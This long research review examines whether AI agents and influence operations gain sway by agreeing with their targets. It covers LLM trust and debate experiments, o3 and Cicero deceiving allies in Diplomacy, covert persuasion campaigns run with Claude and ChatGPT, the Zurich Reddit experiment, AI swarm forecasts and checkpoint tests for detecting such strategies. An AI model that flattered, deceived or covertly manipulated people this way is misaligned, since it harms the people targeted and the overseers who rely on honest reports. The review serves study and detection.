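Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models*, paired two copies of the same model and tried to make one trust the other. They used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3, and built trust in three ways:

- Generated small talk: the two copies chatted for three turns each. In some versions, the copy seeking trust had instructions to show empathy, make jokes, ask questions or pay compliments.
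- A prewritten history: the researchers wrote a friendly conversation themselves and presented it to the other copy as its own past.
- A system prompt, meaning the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. These described an existing relationship, such as a long collaboration.

They then measured trust in three ways. The copy seeking trust asked questions from a psychological scale, including some about the other's faith in it. The two also played investment games, in which one could give the other imaginary money that would multiply and might not be returned. Finally, the copy seeking trust argued against the other's usual answer to a contentious question, or to a question about which of two politicians had done more good. For each question, a model received exactly the same argument regardless of how the researchers had built trust.

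The table gives the change from a fresh conversation, in percentage points, averaged over the three models and all versions of each method.

| Method | Stated faith | Share of $100,000 invested | Answers changed, contentious questions | Answers changed, politicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated small talk | +11 | −1 | +17 | +8 |
| Prewritten history | +9 | −3 | +13 | +4 |
| System prompt | +3 | +8 | +12 | +9 |
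| System prompt and small talk | +10 | −5 | +21 | +12 |

Small talk raised stated trust but not large investments, while the system prompt raised large investments but not stated trust. Across all 24 versions, stated trust had almost no correlation with persuasion, and a correlation of −0.54 with investment when the stakes were $1,000. Buyl and colleagues suspect that the stated trust was largely sycophancy. The other copy asked the questions, often straight after a pleasant chat, and "yes" is the polite reply when someone asks whether you have faith in them. An investment game draws attention to possible losses, and DeepSeek invested less after the trust-building when the stakes were high. A developer who asked agents whether they trusted one another would therefore learn little about which of them another agent could mislead.

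The persuasion test is close to the missing experiment on people, because the argument stayed the same and was unrelated to the earlier chat. It is good evidence that what comes before an argument can affect whether a model accepts it. But the researchers compared friendly chats with no chat, rather than with neutral ones. Small talk without instructions on building rapport raised persuasion on contentious questions by 17 points, about as much as small talk with compliments or empathy. Models may be friendly enough by default, or a neutral exchange, such as one about train times, might have worked just as well. The score also counted any departure from a model's usual answer, so a chat that merely made its answers less stable would have raised it too.

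The copy seeking trust had no instructions to endorse the other's opinions, so the experiment concerns rapport. Opinion conformity between models remains untested.

### Agreeable agents in a debate

Developers sometimes have several models debate a question, hoping they will catch one another's mistakes. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) defines sycophancy in such a debate as excessive agreement that puts harmony ahead of the agent's task. A sycophantic debater drops a correct answer to match another debater's wrong one. If the debate has a judge, a sycophantic one endorses a confident answer without checking it.

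Researchers ran five-round debates between two or three agents, using the models Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Their main measure was how often debates that began in disagreement, with at least one agent right, failed to end with every agent right. On a test of common sense, without a judge, 80% to 86% of these debates failed with two agents and 43% to 52% with three. In some of the failures the agents still disagreed at the end, so the figures overstate how often agents gave way.

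Debate had mixed effects on accuracy. Two copies of Qwen scored 83.6% on the common-sense test, compared with 85.5% for Qwen alone. On a harder academic test, three copies scored 72.1% and one scored 66.5%.

The researchers then gave each debater one of eight levels of agreeableness, from "troublemaker" to "peacemaker". Two Qwen peacemakers scored 82.0% on the common-sense test, the lowest of any Qwen pair. Yao and colleagues recommend mixing agreeable and stubborn agents, but the best of the 45 combinations scored only 83.9%. On a test of some 1,200 questions, that is about three more correct answers than the pair got without these instructions, a difference that chance could easily explain. When Qwen debated Llama, two troublemakers did best. The results are clearer evidence for avoiding very agreeable pairs than for any particular mix.

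Agents that often abandoned correct answers also received high sycophancy scores from another model, GPT-5-mini, with a correlation of 0.90. The correlation is less informative than it looks because GPT-5-mini was instructed to look for agents that changed their answers to match others.

Larger groups of smaller models conform too. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) had teams of ten identical agents debate mathematics and science questions. Agents adopted the most common answer up to 85.5% of the time, and conformity was high even when each agent saw only two others' answers. The debates were no more accurate than having agents revise their answers alone, and they used 2.1 to 3.4 times as much text.

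In all these debates, the agreeable agent is the one that changes its answer, so agreeing reduces its influence. Its partner also has no chance to concede a later question in return, because every question starts a new debate. Researchers could test agreement as a strategy by pairing the same two agents for a series of questions. One agent would concede the early questions, and the researchers would check whether its partner then conceded a later one more readily than it did when the early questions were disputed.

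### One decision-maker and five advisers

Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, studied an agent that decides on a person's behalf after consulting others. They presented the work at ACL 2026, a conference on language processing. The deciding agent read answers and reasons from five other agents, some of which had secret instructions to argue for a wrong answer. The researchers varied four things:

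- Number of opponents. Most models withstood one or two, but accuracy collapsed once three of the five advisers were wrong. With five, the model Gemma 3 12B was right less than 10% of the time.
- Expertise, for which the size of the opponents' model served as a stand-in. Larger models misled the deciding agent more, and smaller ones misled it less.
- Length. A single opponent did more damage with three paragraphs than with one sentence. On questions about social groups where the text contained the answer, the longer argument cost Qwen2.5 14B about 10 percentage points of accuracy.
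- Style. Appeals to credibility or logic lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5 14B on academic questions. The smaller Qwen2.5 7B was no easier to mislead with rhetoric than without it.

The deciding agent did not know which models its advisers were running on, so the effect attributed to "perceived expertise" may instead have come from larger models writing better arguments. Following three advisers out of five is also reasonable if all of them are trying to give the correct answer, and the deciding agent had no warning that some were not.

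Every decision took a single exchange, and no opponent had agreed with the deciding agent beforehand. The result is therefore evidence that agents give way to opponents, but it doesn't test whether agreeing with an agent first makes it more likely to give way. An operator who controlled three of the five planning agents would already outnumber the other two and would have little need to flatter them.

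### Persuasion that spreads through a network

*Belief cascades* are changes of view that pass from one agent to the next. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) reports 4,400 simulations of small social networks with 18 to 42 agents. In every simulation, one agent promoted a policy for ten rounds, and in half of them a second agent opposed it. After each round, the researchers estimated the other agents' stances from the probabilities that their models gave to each possible answer to a fixed question.

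When two persuaders competed, agents tended to move towards the one whose posts they saw. Over a whole run, direct exposure to one persuader was associated with a shift of 0.16 to 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ordinary agents that passed on a persuader's position also had some influence, though usually much less. An agent could therefore benefit from winning over one well-connected agent, as managers did when a chief executive they had flattered recommended them to other boards.

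With a single persuader, agents generally moved towards its position, but the number of its posts they saw made almost no difference. If the posts were persuading the agents, seeing more of them would probably have had a larger effect. This persuader always argued for the policy, so a general tendency to agree with statements could explain some of the movement.

In the second and third rounds, 94% of the agents' messages used a type of appeal that a persuader had already used, but the agents said they had changed their minds in only 0.18% of messages.

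The persuaders had instructions to advocate from the start, so they had little reason to agree first. But they could choose their own rhetoric, and those running on GPT models relied most on appeals to commitment and to what others think. They appealed to liking less when they had a rival.

AI agents can also gain influence by refusing to agree. In *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (2026), a few agents with a fixed bias drew initially neutral agents towards their view, and the neutral agents adopted the minority's way of arguing even more than its position. The psychologist Serge Moscovici had proposed that a small human minority can win influence by being consistent, whereas Hollander's advice was to conform first and dissent later. Researchers could compare the two strategies by having half of the biased agents hold their position throughout and the other half start by agreeing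 with the neutral agents.

### Drifting towards agreement

Groups of models sometimes drift towards the "agree" end of a scale, whoever is arguing for it. In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (Cau, Failla and Rossetti, 2026), 100 agents discussed whether a ship is still the same ship after its crew has replaced every part. Half began by strongly agreeing that it is, and half by strongly disagreeing. When the two camps had enough contact, agents running on Llama 3.2 3B mostly shifted towards agreement. This happened even when only ten agents started out agreeing, provided that agents talked only to the opposite camp.

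Agents running on Gemma 3 4B barely changed their opinions until the researchers told them how opinions were distributed among their neighbours. The study used two small models and one positively worded statement, so it cannot show how common the drift is. If it is common, an agent might have more influence when it asks others to accept a proposal than when it asks them to reject the alternative, because of the wording rather than any trust in the agent.

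*Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte, 2026) used newer models and added a control in which the agents had no discussion. Groups of ten agents gave their views on subsidies for electric cars over 20 rounds. When the researchers gave the agents firm opinions, every agent in the five models tested kept to its side without discussion. With discussion, agents running on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash still formed two camps, but only 60% of those running on Claude Opus 5 ended on the side where they had started.

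When Claude Opus 5 agents began with milder opinions, their views converged about as much without discussion as with it. Without the no-discussion control, this convergence would have looked like agents persuading one another.

In another version, each agent chose which of the others to take seriously and then heard only from them. GPT-4.1 agents preferred peers with similar opinions. On a scale from −1 to 1, the peers they ignored were on average 0.49 further from their own opinion than the peers they kept. GPT-5.6 Sol agents had no such preference. The GPT-4.1 result is the best hint in these studies of why agreeing first might help an agent gain influence, since expressing similar opinions would make GPT-4.1 agents more likely to listen to it, much as the bounded-confidence model assumes. No agent in the experiment tried to start close to the others' opinions and then lead them away.

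Agents may also express agreement before their internal activity fully reflects it. In *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, Simhi, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) had pairs of models with opposing views talk for ten rounds, and trained a classifier to recognise agreement in a model's internal activity. When a model changed its stance, its answers shifted before its internal activity fully did. This resembles compliance without conversion in people. However, the internal measure fluctuated so much that the pattern appeared only in averages over many conversations.

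### Majorities that form by themselves

Agents can settle on a common choice without trying to persuade one another. In a 2026 *Science Advances* study, Giordano De Marzo, Claudio Castellano and David Garcia gave agents two equally good options and showed each one what the others were choosing. All ten models tended to follow the majority, according to the University of Konstanz's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*.

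The researchers describe this with a formula that physicists use for magnets. Let m be the share of agents choosing option A minus the share choosing option B. In its standard form, the formula gives the probability that an agent chooses A as

p = ½(1 + tanh(βm)),

where β is the "majority force", the strength of the tendency to follow others. Suppose 60 agents in 100 choose A, so that m is 0.2. If β is 2, each agent next chooses A with a probability of 0.69, and the majority grows. If β is 0.5, the probability is only 0.55, and the majority shrinks. The dividing line is β = 1.

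An earlier version of the study, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), explains that β tends to be smaller in larger groups, so each model has a maximum group size beyond which its agents stop reaching a consensus. According to the university, the maximum was about 30 agents for the simplest models and up to about 1,000 for the most capable.

No agent in this study had an aim, and none earned anyone's trust. But the formula suggests that an operator might sway a group with a few planted agents, which would only have to vote early and never change their choice. Suppose ten planted agents always choose A while the other 90 are evenly split. Then m is 0.1, and with β = 2 each of the 90 next chooses A about 60% of the time, which widens A's lead.

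### Alliances and betrayals in games

Negotiation games come closest to the full two-stage pattern, because a player can win an ally's trust and later profit from betraying it. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe and need one another's support to advance, but their promises are not binding.

In 2025 the media company Every had language models play Diplomacy against one another. Alex Duffy, who led the project, described a game in which OpenAI's o3 persuaded Claude Opus 4 to abandon its ally, Gemini 2.5 Pro, by promising a four-way draw, which the rules did not allow. Soon after Claude changed sides, o3 eliminated it and won the game.

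An earlier case involved human players. Meta built Cicero, which combined a language model with strategic planning, to be largely honest when playing the game Diplomacy. Peter Park and colleagues (2024) found game records in which Cicero, playing as France, agreed with Germany to move against England and then promised to protect England.

In both games a player gained trust and used it, so AI systems can evidently carry out the second stage. It is less clear that agreement earned the trust. Claude Opus 4 may have changed sides because a draw looked like a good result, and it might have accepted the same offer from a curt and disagreeable ally. Diplomacy also rewards betrayal, and every player knows this, so a model that betrays an ally in the game may behave differently in a planning chat.

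Social-deduction games such as Werewolf add voting. A few players are secretly traitors, and the rest try to identify them and vote them out. A traitor can use opinion conformity as cover by supporting any popular accusation against someone else. Pedro Curvo's *The Traitors* (2025) studied language models in such a game. According to Buyl and colleagues' summary, larger models were better at deceiving others but also easier to deceive. Ko and colleagues similarly found that rhetoric misled the larger Qwen model more than the smaller one. We therefore should not assume that more capable agents will recognise insincere agreement.

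A stricter test would keep a player's moves fixed and vary only its early messages. In one version, the player would praise and endorse its ally's plans. In the other, it would exchange only the information they needed. In both, the player would later ask for the same risky favour, such as leaving a border undefended. If the ally agreed more often in the first version, the praise and endorsement would have increased the player's influence.

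### Why people may react differently

When Buyl and colleagues had two copies of a model talk, each received the other's messages in the format normally reserved for a human user. Unlike the people in the planning group, models have learned from preference training to please users, so some of the apparent trust between agents may be ordinary sycophancy towards whoever is in the user's role.

The agents in these studies were also often copies of one model. Ko and colleagues found that advisers from the deciding agent's own model family could mislead it more than the more capable GPT-4o could. People with different jobs and histories are less alike than these agents, so an argument that sways one of them is less likely to sway the others.

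Most of these agents had not interacted before and had nothing at stake. In a human group, someone who followed bad advice may remember who gave it, and the others may hear about it. Buyl and colleagues call comparisons between their results and human psychology speculative, and *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* did not check its simulations against data on people.

Models also differ too much for a single result to carry over. In the same discussion of car subsidies, GPT-4.1 agents stayed in two camps, while many Claude Opus 5 agents changed sides. We have no reason to think people resemble one model more than the other.

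However, when agents make decisions for people, the results matter even if people would have reacted differently. If the five members let their agents choose the ticketing company, all five will have to honour the contract, even any member who would have ignored the small talk.

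## Do influence operations work by agreeing with their targets?

Many influence operations use accounts that pose as people who share their targets' opinions. Russian operators did this on Twitter around the 2016 US election, and others now do it with the help of language models. Agreement has won such accounts followers and likes, but studies of the Russian campaign found no measurable change in opinion. The AI-assisted operations that spread furthest in 2026 did so through news outlets and had little need to build rapport with their targets.

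### Friendly accounts run by people

On 22 August 2019, a Twitter account called @IamTyraJackson posted two pictures of Warrick Dunn, a former American football player, and praised his charity's work building houses for single mothers. The post got almost 290,000 likes. Warren and Linvill, who study propaganda at Clemson University, wrote in Rolling Stone that November that they believed the account was run by successors of the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation behind a large covert campaign on American social media around the 2016 election.

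According to Warren and Linvill, the account attracted followers with heartwarming posts and used that following to spread division and distrust. "Tyra" and related accounts wrote about police targeting Black people in Las Vegas and about a well-known rape case. They also attacked moderate politicians, for example by telling followers that Joe Biden did not deserve their votes.

This was an undemanding agreement strategy because the accounts did not ask their followers to change sides. A left-wing reader who already doubted Biden needed to change their views only a little to share an attack on him. In the bounded-confidence model's terms, the operators stayed well within their followers' tolerance and pulled them towards the end of the scale they already favoured.

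Some posts promoted no position. Another Russian account, @PoliteMelanie, had 20,000 followers, mostly educated, urban and left-wing. In 2018 it posted an invented survey in which most conservative Christians said they would disown a child who turned out to be a "homo sapiens". The joke got nearly 300,000 likes. Warren and Linvill think it was meant to make one group of Americans feel disgust at another.

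These numbers cannot show whether the friendly posts made the divisive ones more effective. A post about the police in Las Vegas got more than 100,000 likes, perhaps because many readers already shared the concern. To measure the effect of the friendly posts, researchers would have to compare responses to the same post from accounts with and without a friendly history.

### Whom the Russian accounts engaged with

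For *Engaging with others*, Linvill and Warren later analysed how the agency's English-language accounts dealt with outsiders between 2015 and 2017. Most of the accounts that did so posed as right-wing Americans, as left-wing Americans (often Black activists) or as players of hashtag games. Their behaviour went through three periods:

- Introduction: the accounts replied to prominent people in the networks they wanted to join. Replies to outsiders made up about 15% of a new political account's output, and fell below 5% over its first 1,000 tweets.
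- Growth: they posted a roughly equal mix of their own material and retweets of outsiders, and gained followers steadily.
- Amplification: from the autumn of 2016, more than 90% of the political accounts' output consisted of retweets of outsiders.

The accounts amplified over 100,000 outsiders, most of whom had fairly few followers and shared the politics professed by the Russian account that amplified them. The evidence for shared politics is rough, since it comes from the words in people's profiles in January 2019. Ordinary partisans also retweet people they agree with. On 6 October 2016, the left-wing and right-wing accounts both sharply increased their output and began to retweet outsiders almost exclusively. This timing is more revealing than the shared politics, because genuine users on opposite sides would hardly have changed their habits on the same day.

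In this last period, the agency switched from using agreement to prepare people for a different message to choosing which real people others would hear. The planning agent could do something similar by repeating the arguments of the two members who already favour its ticketing company, without trying to win over anyone else. Linvill and Warren inferred the agency's purpose from the accounts' behaviour and did not measure whether the people it amplified gained followers or posted more as a result.

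### Effects on opinion

Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) compared survey answers from about 1,500 Americans with the agency's posts that had appeared in their Twitter feeds during the 2016 campaign. Just 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure. The most exposed users were mostly strong Republicans. Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in people's attitudes, polarisation or voting.

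Christopher Bail and colleagues (2020) reached a similar result for late 2017. They surveyed more than 1,200 American Twitter users twice and found that interacting with the agency's accounts had no substantial effect on six measures of political attitudes and behaviour. The people who interacted with the accounts tended to be highly polarised already.

Neither study rules out every effect. In a sample of 1,500, the most exposed 1% are 15 people. If all 15 had moved ten points on a 100-point scale, the sample's average would have moved by a tenth of a point, which no survey of this size could detect. Neither study randomly assigned people to see the posts. The agency also wanted to spread distrust, which might not show up in questions about candidates and policies.

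Agreement may help explain why the effects were so small. An account that voices one side's opinions attracts people on that side, who have little room to move further in the same direction. To change minds, an operator would have to befriend people who disagree with its aim and then gradually shift its stated position. Neither of Linvill and Warren's descriptions of the agency includes this tactic. Researchers tried it on real people in the earlier Twitter trial of pacing and leading. The results were mixed, and the effects faded once the accounts stopped posting.

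### Operations in which AI manages the accounts

Liking and answering thousands of strangers' posts used to take a large staff. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a commercial operation that used Claude for much of this work. Its operator ran over 100 fake accounts on Twitter/X and Facebook for clients outside the United States. Each account had a consistent persona with its own politics. Claude wrote comments and decided whether an account should like, share, comment on or ignore a particular post, based on the clients' political aims.

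The accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real users. None of their content went viral. The operator focused on sustained engagement that promoted moderate political views.

This is how an operator might behave if it wanted to earn trust before using it. In the pacing-and-leading trial, followers responded better to the gradual shift in its second month when the account also liked their posts. But Anthropic does not report how often Claude chose to like a post rather than object to it, or whether any account changed its message after winning someone's goodwill. The operator may also have been patient because accounts that post steadily and moderately are less likely to get banned.

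Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers nine later operations, several of which adapted to what their audiences already believed. A French advertising agency ran about 70 fake local news sites and had Claude rewrite the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences. Each audience could read a version that agreed with it, much as the treasurer and the organiser could each hear what they wanted in a private chat. But the agency also changed sides depending on who paid, so the opposite slants may simply have served different clients. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and most of those Anthropic identified drew little visible engagement.

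Other operators hid their aims at first. A platform aimed at Malaysian voters managed about 1,000 fake accounts and made each one look like an ordinary user's for a while before using it in the operation. A network linked to an exiled Iranian opposition movement ran Instagram accounts whose first posts did not name the movement. The Unification Church's recruiters had similarly left Moon out of the first lecture.

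The Iranian network also exploited the trust people already had in a real activist. Its operators had Claude read about 8,400 of his Telegram posts, copy his style and hold live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise the account was AI-assisted. The operators compiled psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran from the archived messages, and sent an invented news headline to more than 30 contacts at once. Anthropic does not report how many believed it. Impersonation lets an operator skip the weeks of friendly messages that a romance scam needs, but only if the target already trusts somebody the operator can imitate.

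### Encouraging a critic

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes the clearest attempt to influence a particular person by agreeing with them. Operators who probably worked for a private company in China posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States, including students, mothers and clerks. They asked ChatGPT to write messages encouraging a YouTuber, apparently a former Chinese police officer living in the United States, to speak about the failures of US policy. OpenAI considered the tactic new.

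The YouTuber already criticised the United States, so the operators did not need to change his mind. They wanted him to criticise it more. Approval from apparent fans in his own community might have encouraged him to do so, and would have been hard to recognise as persuasion. But OpenAI does not report whether he received the messages or changed what he talked about. A useful test would compare his videos before and after the messages with those of similar YouTubers who received none.

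The same operators also agreed with a wider public. They posted comments blaming data centres for rising electricity bills, a worry many Americans already had, alongside links to real news stories. A planning document they uploaded recommended building trustworthy personas through posts about everyday life and lifestyle. OpenAI depends on data centres, so it has an interest in how people see their critics, but it reported that the campaign had gained little authentic engagement.

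### Operations that borrow authority

In October 2026 OpenAI published *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, about one Russian and one Iranian operation. Neither relied mainly on agreement.

The Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America, mostly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the centre hired locals who apparently did not know whom they were working for. These employees did much of the centre's published research themselves, in good faith. The operators used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents and write scripts for audio recordings, and some of the resulting claims spread widely enough to prompt official denials.

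One of their tricks depended on provoking people. The operators claimed to have emailed schools in Peru under the name of Lima's education authority, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that referred to Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whom many Poles revile. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press. The trick exploited existing resentments, but the operators did not have to befriend anyone. OpenAI warns that they took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

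The Iranian operation invented seven journalists, used ChatGPT to polish their articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran, and pitched the articles to editors. Small and medium-sized outlets published or republished nearly 100 of them. The operators also produced batches of social media comments, which attracted few likes, views or replies.

A smaller Russian operation combined false authority with direct approaches to individuals. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a website for a supposed think tank, the International Burke Institute. OpenAI checked 36 of its articles and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. The operators used ChatGPT to write replies to real people's posts on Substack, a newsletter platform. These replies usually asked the person to follow the institute, which left almost no time to build rapport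 first.

Both companies rate operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for content confined to one community on one platform, to 6. These are some of the ratings they gave in 2026:

| Operation | Main route to an audience | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Kenyan posts imitating public opinion | Fake ordinary citizens | 1 |
| French agency's news sites | Fake outlets with slants to suit each audience | 2 |
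| Malaysian election platform | Fake accounts and a fake news site | 2 |
| Iranian comments | Fake commenters | 2 |
| International Burke Institute | Fake think tank and Telegram channels | 3 (lower end) |
| Iranian articles | Real outlets, under fake bylines | 4 |
| Russian-run radio in the Central African Republic | Radio, Telegram and local news | 4 |
| Russian research centre in Latin America | Fake institution and real news coverage | 5 |

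The pattern is consistent with OpenAI's conclusion, reported in Bot Mutiny, that operations placing content in real media tend to reach further than those that depend on fake social media accounts. OpenAI drew this conclusion from the 30 operations it has exposed.

But the scale mostly measures how far content spreads, so it is a poor measure of whether an agreement strategy works. An operator who spent a year quietly befriending ten officials would get a low score unless someone found evidence that it had affected policy. The companies also see only the operations that use their models, and they often ban accounts that haven't yet built an audience. Patient operations aimed at a few people may be rare or just hard to find.

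Even when a campaign spreads widely, that does not show that it changed anyone's mind. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that generative AI can increase the quantity and improve the quality of foreign campaigns, but considers it an open question whether these campaigns influence public opinion.

### An undisclosed experiment on Reddit

One team did measure whether covert AI accounts changed people's minds. Over about four months, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 comments written by language models on ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum where people award a "delta" to comments that change their view. The accounts posed as human. The forum's moderators told users about the experiment in April 2025.

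The researchers compared three kinds of comment. For generic comments, the model saw only the post it was answering. For personalised comments, it also received guesses about the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had made from the person's earlier posts. The third kind came from a model trained on comments that had already won deltas. According to the team's draft, the success rates were:

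| Comments | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| Personalised | 18% |
| Generic | 17% |
| Trained on successful comments | 9% |
| Ordinary users (baseline) | about 3% |

A delta is a better sign of influence than a like because the person who posted the opinion has to say that their view has changed. The comparison with ordinary users is less secure because the researchers did not assign human commenters to posts at random, and some of them may have written a single line or arrived after the discussion had ended. Personalisation made hardly any difference, as in the AISI experiments.

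The experiment does not show whether affirmation helped. The forum's rules require anyone who replies directly to a post to challenge some part of it, so a comment that only agreed would have broken them. The models could still affirm the poster before arguing, and probably often did, since Dönmez and Falenska found that models expressed trust in nearly all their replies to posts from this forum. But the Zurich team did not vary affirmation or report results for it. A first step would be to label the comments for affirmation and check which earned deltas. Even so, an account that has written only one comment to someone has not earned any trust that it could use later.

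Some of the comments tried to gain credibility through an invented identity. The accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. A false identity can make a stranger seem to have relevant experience, or to belong to the reader's own group, without any earlier friendly contact.

These inventions were among the moderators' main objections. The users had not consented to take part, the forum banned undisclosed AI comments, and the researchers had profiled people from their posting history. The researchers had also told the models that the users had given informed consent. They replied that telling people about the experiment would have made it unrealistic, that they had checked every comment for harm, and that the public needed to know how persuasive AI could be. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion with saved posts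 from the same forum, without experimenting on its users.

The need for realism does not justify inventing a history of sexual violence, which the comparison between generic and personalised comments did not require. That need is still a serious argument, because people who know they are talking to an AI may respond differently. The university gave the lead researcher a warning, Reddit threatened legal action, and the team decided not to publish, so other researchers have no full paper to check.

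### The forecast about AI swarms

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, argue that AI could overcome the limits of the old Russian campaign. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that

- keep persistent identities and memories;
- work towards shared goals while varying their tone and content;
- adapt in real time to how people and platforms respond;
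- need little human oversight;
- can operate on several platforms.

Their article, published in *Science* in January 2026, describes both things that had already happened and things that might. Deepfakes had appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. Language models had changed firmly held beliefs in laboratory experiments. A pro-Kremlin network called Pravda had copied articles across hundreds of websites that few people read, apparently so that AI companies would collect them as training data.

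The tactics closest to an agreement strategy are projections. Schroeder and colleagues think swarms could map social networks, enter vulnerable communities with appeals suited to each one, and stay for long periods, gradually changing how members talk. Agents in different communities could also voice the same opinion until people on every side seemed to hold it. They expect people to follow this false consensus, much as participants in group experiments conform to an apparent majority. One operator might run thousands of personas and test millions of small variations in wording.

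Schroeder and colleagues say these harms depend partly on whether platforms keep rewarding engagement over authenticity. People may also move to smaller groups or rely more on verified news outlets, and a platform that lost many users because of fake conversation would have a commercial reason to act.

Some features of a swarm have since appeared in practice. The Malaysian platform managed about 1,000 personas. Several operations in Anthropic's 2026 report kept their instructions in files that the model reused across many sessions, and one in Bangladesh produced and scheduled fake news videos with little human oversight. But people still chose the political messages, and Anthropic found no case in which fake accounts had built a consensus among real users. Most of the content it found drew little or no engagement from real people.

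It is also uncertain how much cheap labour would help. Schroeder and colleagues cite the finding that 1% of users saw 70% of the Russian agency's content, and note that relying on human staff limited how much an operation could post and how quickly it could adapt. But if the agency had posted ten times as much to the same followers, the same 1% would still have seen most of it. A swarm would do better only if its agents won followers among people who did not already agree with the operator. Many agents could try this at once, each agreeing with a different community, but they would then have to change the subject or their position without losing those followers.

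The group experiments also differ from social media in that their participants had to read what every agent wrote, whereas a Twitter user can scroll past a stranger's post or never see it. A false majority is more plausible in a neighbourhood chat with 20 members, where five agents would be a noticeable share and everyone reads the messages.

### What simulated campaigns can show

Researchers can study a swarm without deceiving anyone by simulating the whole platform. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando and colleagues (2025) instructed some AI agents to run an influence campaign among other AI agents that played ordinary users. The campaign agents worked under one of three arrangements: they shared only a goal, they also knew who their teammates were, or they discussed and voted on a common plan.

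When the campaign agents were more organised, they responded to one another more often and more positively, repeated more similar messages and amplified them at closer intervals. Agents that only knew who their teammates were coordinated almost as well as agents that discussed a plan and voted on it. A few agents that recognise their allies could therefore create the appearance of popular agreement without an operator scripting how they support one another.

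This is good evidence about how agents might run a campaign, and it could help platforms catch them. Schroeder and colleagues recommend testing detection systems on simulated swarms, because defenders cannot see how real ones make decisions. A detector could look for groups of accounts that praise and repeat one another unusually often, even when each message looks harmless.

The simulation is much weaker evidence about persuasion. Language models played the ordinary users, and they often conform to one another and sometimes drift towards agreement whoever is arguing. These simulated users had no friends outside the platform, no jobs and no long-standing loyalty to a party. Most of the agreement that Orlando and colleagues measured was also among the campaign agents. To study an agreement strategy, researchers could instruct half the campaign agents to endorse ordinary users' opinions on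 other subjects before promoting their cause, and the other half to promote it from the start. If the results differed, the strategy would be worth testing on people who had agreed to take part, but researchers could not infer the size of the effect on people from the simulation.

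## How could this behaviour be detected during training?

Before releasing a model, developers can look for an agreement strategy by testing the model's checkpoints, the copies they save at intervals during training. If a behaviour becomes more common from one checkpoint to the next, the training in between probably caused the increase. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 4 was the first family of models whose alignment Anthropic assessed during training.

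An agreement strategy is hard to find because each message may be harmless on its own. An agent that tells a treasurer the small hall is sensible and tells an organiser the large one is a strong idea is being ordinarily polite in each message. The pattern is in whom the agent agrees with, when, and what it recommends afterwards. Commercial filters flagged none of the romance-scam dialogues that Gressel and colleagues gave them, and OpenAI's tests before the April 2025 update failed to detect that the model was flattering users. A useful test has to compare conversations, or follow one until the agent makes a request or recommendation.

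### Varying who is listening

A paired test presents a model with the same claim in two versions of a conversation, changing one fact about the person who makes it. Suppose a developer writes 200 planning chats, each in two versions, in which a group member proposes using a small hall. In the first version, that member will later choose the ticketing company, and the model earns a commission if they pick a particular one. In the second, someone outside the chat will choose the company. The model endorses the proposal in 78% of chats in the first version and 61% in the second.

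The gap is 17 percentage points. If we treat the two sets of chats as independent, its standard error is

√(0.78 × 0.22/200 + 0.61 × 0.39/200) ≈ 0.045,

or 4.5 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 8 to 26 points. Chance is an unlikely explanation.

The gap still has several possible causes. The model may have learned to defer to anyone in charge, or it may assume that the person who chooses the company knows more about the conference. To find out whether the commission matters, the developer can run both versions again without it. Suppose the gap is then 12 points, which is 5 points different from the original. With 200 chats in each of the four versions, the margin of error on that difference is about 13 points. Doubling the number of chats in each version would only reduce the margin to 9 points, the same as in the original comparison.

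Researchers have run simpler paired tests on factual questions. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven small open models multiple-choice questions together with a user's wrong opinion. On average, the models chose the user's answer 63.7% of the time. They agreed more often when the prompt used "I believe" than when it used "They believe". Claims of expertise changed the rate by at most 4.4 percentage points in any model.

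Guo and colleagues, by contrast, found that models gave way more often to users who seemed more expert. Most of their models were larger, and the user objected after the model had answered instead of giving an opinion beforehand. Either difference could explain why the results conflict. A developer who wants to know whether a model defers to status will have to test that model.

Guo and colleagues also show why a developer should measure how certain a checkpoint is of its answers. On economics questions, Llama 3.3 70B switched to the user's suggestion 7.0% of the time when it had given the same answer in all 100 earlier attempts, and 77.2% of the time when its answers had varied. A checkpoint that has become less certain could therefore look more sycophantic even if its tendency to please people has not changed.

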